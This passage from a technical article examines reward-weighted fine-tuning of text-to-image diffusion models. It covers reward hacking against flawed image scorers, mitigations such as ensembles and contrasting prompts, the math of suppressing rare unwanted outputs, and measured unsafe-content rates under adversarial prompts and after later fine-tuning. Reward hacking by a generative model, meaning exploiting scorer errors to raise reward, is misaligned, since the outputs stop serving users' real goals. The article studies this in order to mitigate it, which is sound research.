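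Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the errors behind such results. They collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb or a distorted racket. HPS, an earlier version of HPSv3, scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, which is worse than guessing. ImageReward, the best of the eight existing scoring models, did so in 68%, with ties counted as half.

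They also trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by denoising, on several of these rewards. With HPS as the reward, the 7-billion-parameter version's aesthetic score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The 1-billion-parameter version's realism score rose under the same reward, from 0.36 to 0.45. A reward that misses some differences in quality can still help a weak model, and may start to do harm only once the model is good enough that the remaining differences are ones the reward misses.

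### Ensembles, contrasting prompts and early stopping

Averaging several scoring models reduces errors that they don't share. In the example with flawed images, suppose a second scoring model gives the flawed images their true energy of 5. Averaging this with the first model's −6 gives −0.5, and at β = 2 the share of flawed images drops from 69% to 0.004%. If both models fail to detect the flaw, averaging doesn't help. Hong and colleagues found this limit when they trained the larger Janus-Pro on HPS together with an object detector. Realism rose slightly, to 0.57, but the images still had structural defects, which neither reward reliably detects. Adding a scoring model built to find such defects raised realism to 0.65.

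GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, uses an ensemble differently. It trains on one reward and compares each image's rank under that reward with its average rank under two others. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rank under the trained reward is furthest above their average rank under the other two. As the table shows, this kept nearly all of the gain in the trained score. On GenEval, however, the HPSv3 score still ended below its starting value. GARDO also resets its reference model from time to time, so the penalty limits how fast the model drifts more than how far.

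Scoring an image against contrasting prompts removes another kind of error. For an image x and prompt c, Kim and colleagues replace the reward r(x, c) with

exp(r(x, c)/τ) / Σ exp(r(x, c′)/τ),

where the sum runs over c and a set of similar prompts with different meanings, and τ is a temperature. For "two dogs", the set might include "three dogs". If the image scores equally well for both, its normalised score is at most one half. Anything that raises the reward equally for every prompt, such as saturated colours, cancels.

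Over all 550 prompts, PickScore alone ranked good images above bad ones 76.4% of the time. Contrasting prompts written by a language model raised this to 78.0%, and adding ImageReward in an ensemble raised it to 82.2%. Random prompts lowered it to 64.1%. Kim and colleagues tuned the temperature and the ensemble penalty on this same benchmark, which probably inflated the result a little.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator with reward-weighted regression. They generated 100 images per prompt, kept the best ten and used the rewards as weights. In human comparisons on 30 prompts, models trained with the combined score won on prompt matching about twice as often as they lost, with similar image quality. A policy gradient method improved prompt matching more but reduced image quality. They suspect this happened because their annotators had mainly judged how well the images matched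 the prompt. The formula may also contribute, because image quality raises the reward for every prompt and so cancels out along with the saturated colours. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, from 2025, takes a related approach, using positive and negative prompts to get rewards and penalties from a single scoring model.

Early stopping limits how far training can exploit an error in the energy. In repeated energy weighting, it amounts to choosing a lower final β. It is hard to know when to stop, because the measured energy in the toy table does not show when training starts to exploit the error. Kim and colleagues stopped at the first checkpoint where the most images beat the original model's, but they judged this with the same score they trained on, so errors in the score could also mislead the stopping rule. Hong and colleagues saw several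 measures collapse soon after 1,200 of about 3,000 planned steps of HPS training. A separate scoring model or a small panel of people could have detected the collapse. Neither study separates the benefit of early stopping from that of a better reward.

### How rare the exponential makes an output

Now suppose the energy is right. If a fraction π of samples from p are unwanted and their energy is higher by Δ, their share under q is

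π exp(−βΔ) / (1 − π + π exp(−βΔ)).

With π = 1% and Δ = 1, β = 5 leaves 0.0068% of outputs unwanted. A service that generates ten million images a day would produce about 680 unwanted ones daily. Reducing the rate to one in a million takes a β of about 9.2, and each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 to β. Only negative weights or outright removal would go further.

This kind of suppression barely reduces the effective sample size. Even if the weight of the unwanted 1% fell to zero, the other 99% would keep equal weights. One could therefore set β very high or delete the unwanted examples, but either approach works only as well as the detector that finds them. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) checked a combination of two standard detectors against human labels on 250 images and found that it missed 11% of the unsafe ones. If a detector misses 11% of the unwanted samples and gives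 them the energy of ordinary ones, their share can't fall below 0.11% at any β. That is 16 times the 0.0068% that exact energies would give at β = 5.

### Why a low loss is not enough

Small errors in fitting q matter even more. Suppose a model generates from q 99% of the time and from the original p the other 1%, and 1% of p's outputs are unwanted. Samples from p then contribute unwanted outputs at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the target rate was one in a million, the actual rate is about 100 times the target.

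This would barely change the average loss. For a diffusion model with a stochastic sampler and suitable weights on noise levels, KL(q‖r) is at most the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, where r is the distribution the model generates. If one output in a million is unwanted under q and one in a thousand under r, and the two distributions otherwise agree, KL(q‖r) is only about 0.001. Ruling out even a rate ten times the target would require a divergence below about 0.000007, which is far too small to verify from a noisy loss on a finite test set.

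Counting unwanted outputs is more direct but takes many samples. If a test of n independent samples finds no unwanted output, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million samples with no unwanted output.

### Where the old behaviour survives

Weighted training also does little to change the network's predictions in the regions it should avoid. At a noised point that only unwanted samples could have produced, their shared weight cancels out of the best prediction, leaving it unchanged. At β = 5 in the example above, the loss also gives errors there less than 1% of their usual weight. The tuned model can therefore still finish an unwanted image, and an error in the early, high-noise steps of sampling can lead it to produce one.

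The same cancellation occurs for prompts when each prompt has its own normaliser. The overall rate of unwanted images can be 1% even if nearly every image is unwanted for some prompts.

| Unwanted share for a prompt under p | Share at β = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0068% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% |

If all images for a prompt are equally bad, all their weights are 1 and training changes nothing for that prompt. A network may carry over what it learned from other prompts, but the loss doesn't require this. People looking for failures will seek out such prompts, so the average failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to the rate they will find.

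### Tests on unsafe content

The available safety tests cover preference tuning, policy gradients and concept erasure, but not energy weighting itself. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images. For each unsafe prompt, the preferred image came from a rewritten, safe version of that prompt. The model would rarely generate such images from the unsafe prompt itself, so supplying them avoids the problem in the last row of the table. Automatic detectors measured the rates below, which are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

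| Prompts | Unsafe before tuning | Unsafe after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts of the same type as in training | 51% | 7% |
| I2P, written by people | 36% | 11% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, written by people | 52% | 16% |
| Four sets of adversarial prompts | 43–67% | 7–12% |

The reduction is large and extends to adversarial prompts, but the remaining rates are still far above one in a million. If every prompt behaved alike and tuning were an exact tilt, the first row would correspond to βΔ = 2.6 and the second to only 1.5. Reaching one in a million from 51% would require βΔ = 13.9. Image quality changed little, with the Fréchet inception distance rising from 69.8 to 71.0.

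*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a policy gradient method. The reward measures how well an image matches its prompt, after shifting the representation of unsafe prompts towards safe descriptions. On I2P, the share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, and the number of exposed body parts found by a nudity detector fell from 646 to 31. A variant with only unsafe reference descriptions reduced the detections to 15, but 33.4% of its images were still inappropriate overall.

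A reward can also be too simple. When Kumar and colleagues penalised only similarity to unsafe prompts, the mean unsafe score on nudity prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the Fréchet inception distance rose from 91 to 167. Their full reward lowered the unsafe score to 0.002, with a distance of 99. A likely reason for the loss of image quality, given in *ForceForget* (2026), is that a safety detector recognises only certain content, so training on its score alone may push a model towards arbitrary images.

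The lowest attack success rate comes from a method that changes how the model represents prompts. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tuned only the text encoder, moving its representations of unsafe prompts towards those of safe ones. This cut the average rate from 67.6% to 1.2%. They also showed that the usual quality measures can miss damage to harmless prompts. A similar earlier method improved the Fréchet inception distance but lowered the TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6. TIFA uses questions about each image to check its objects, counts and colours. Their version kept the score at 75.4 by preserving the distances between prompts.

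Safety can also weaken when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmless data. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), people labelled 43 images from a safety-edited FLUX model as safe. After further fine-tuning, 12 of the corresponding images got a different label, though not always "unsafe". Alam and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 models that had been edited with 11 concept-erasure methods. Their robustness score is 1/(1 + exp(Δh)), where Δh is the rise in harmfulness, so 0.5 means no change and a lower score means the model became more harmful. After full fine-tuning on ordinary captioned photographs, four of the 11 models scored below 0.5 on the main set of harmful prompts, and six scored below 0.5 on a set of adversarial prompts.

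The loss of safety seems milder than the general collapse Alam and colleagues describe. If harmfulness runs from 0 to 100, as in their safety score, then by their formula the lowest robustness they report, 0.011, corresponds to a rise in harmfulness of only 4.5 percentage points. Several models became safer by the same measure. The type of fine-tuning also mattered, as just two of the 11 models scored below 0.5 on the main set when only small added adapters were trained.
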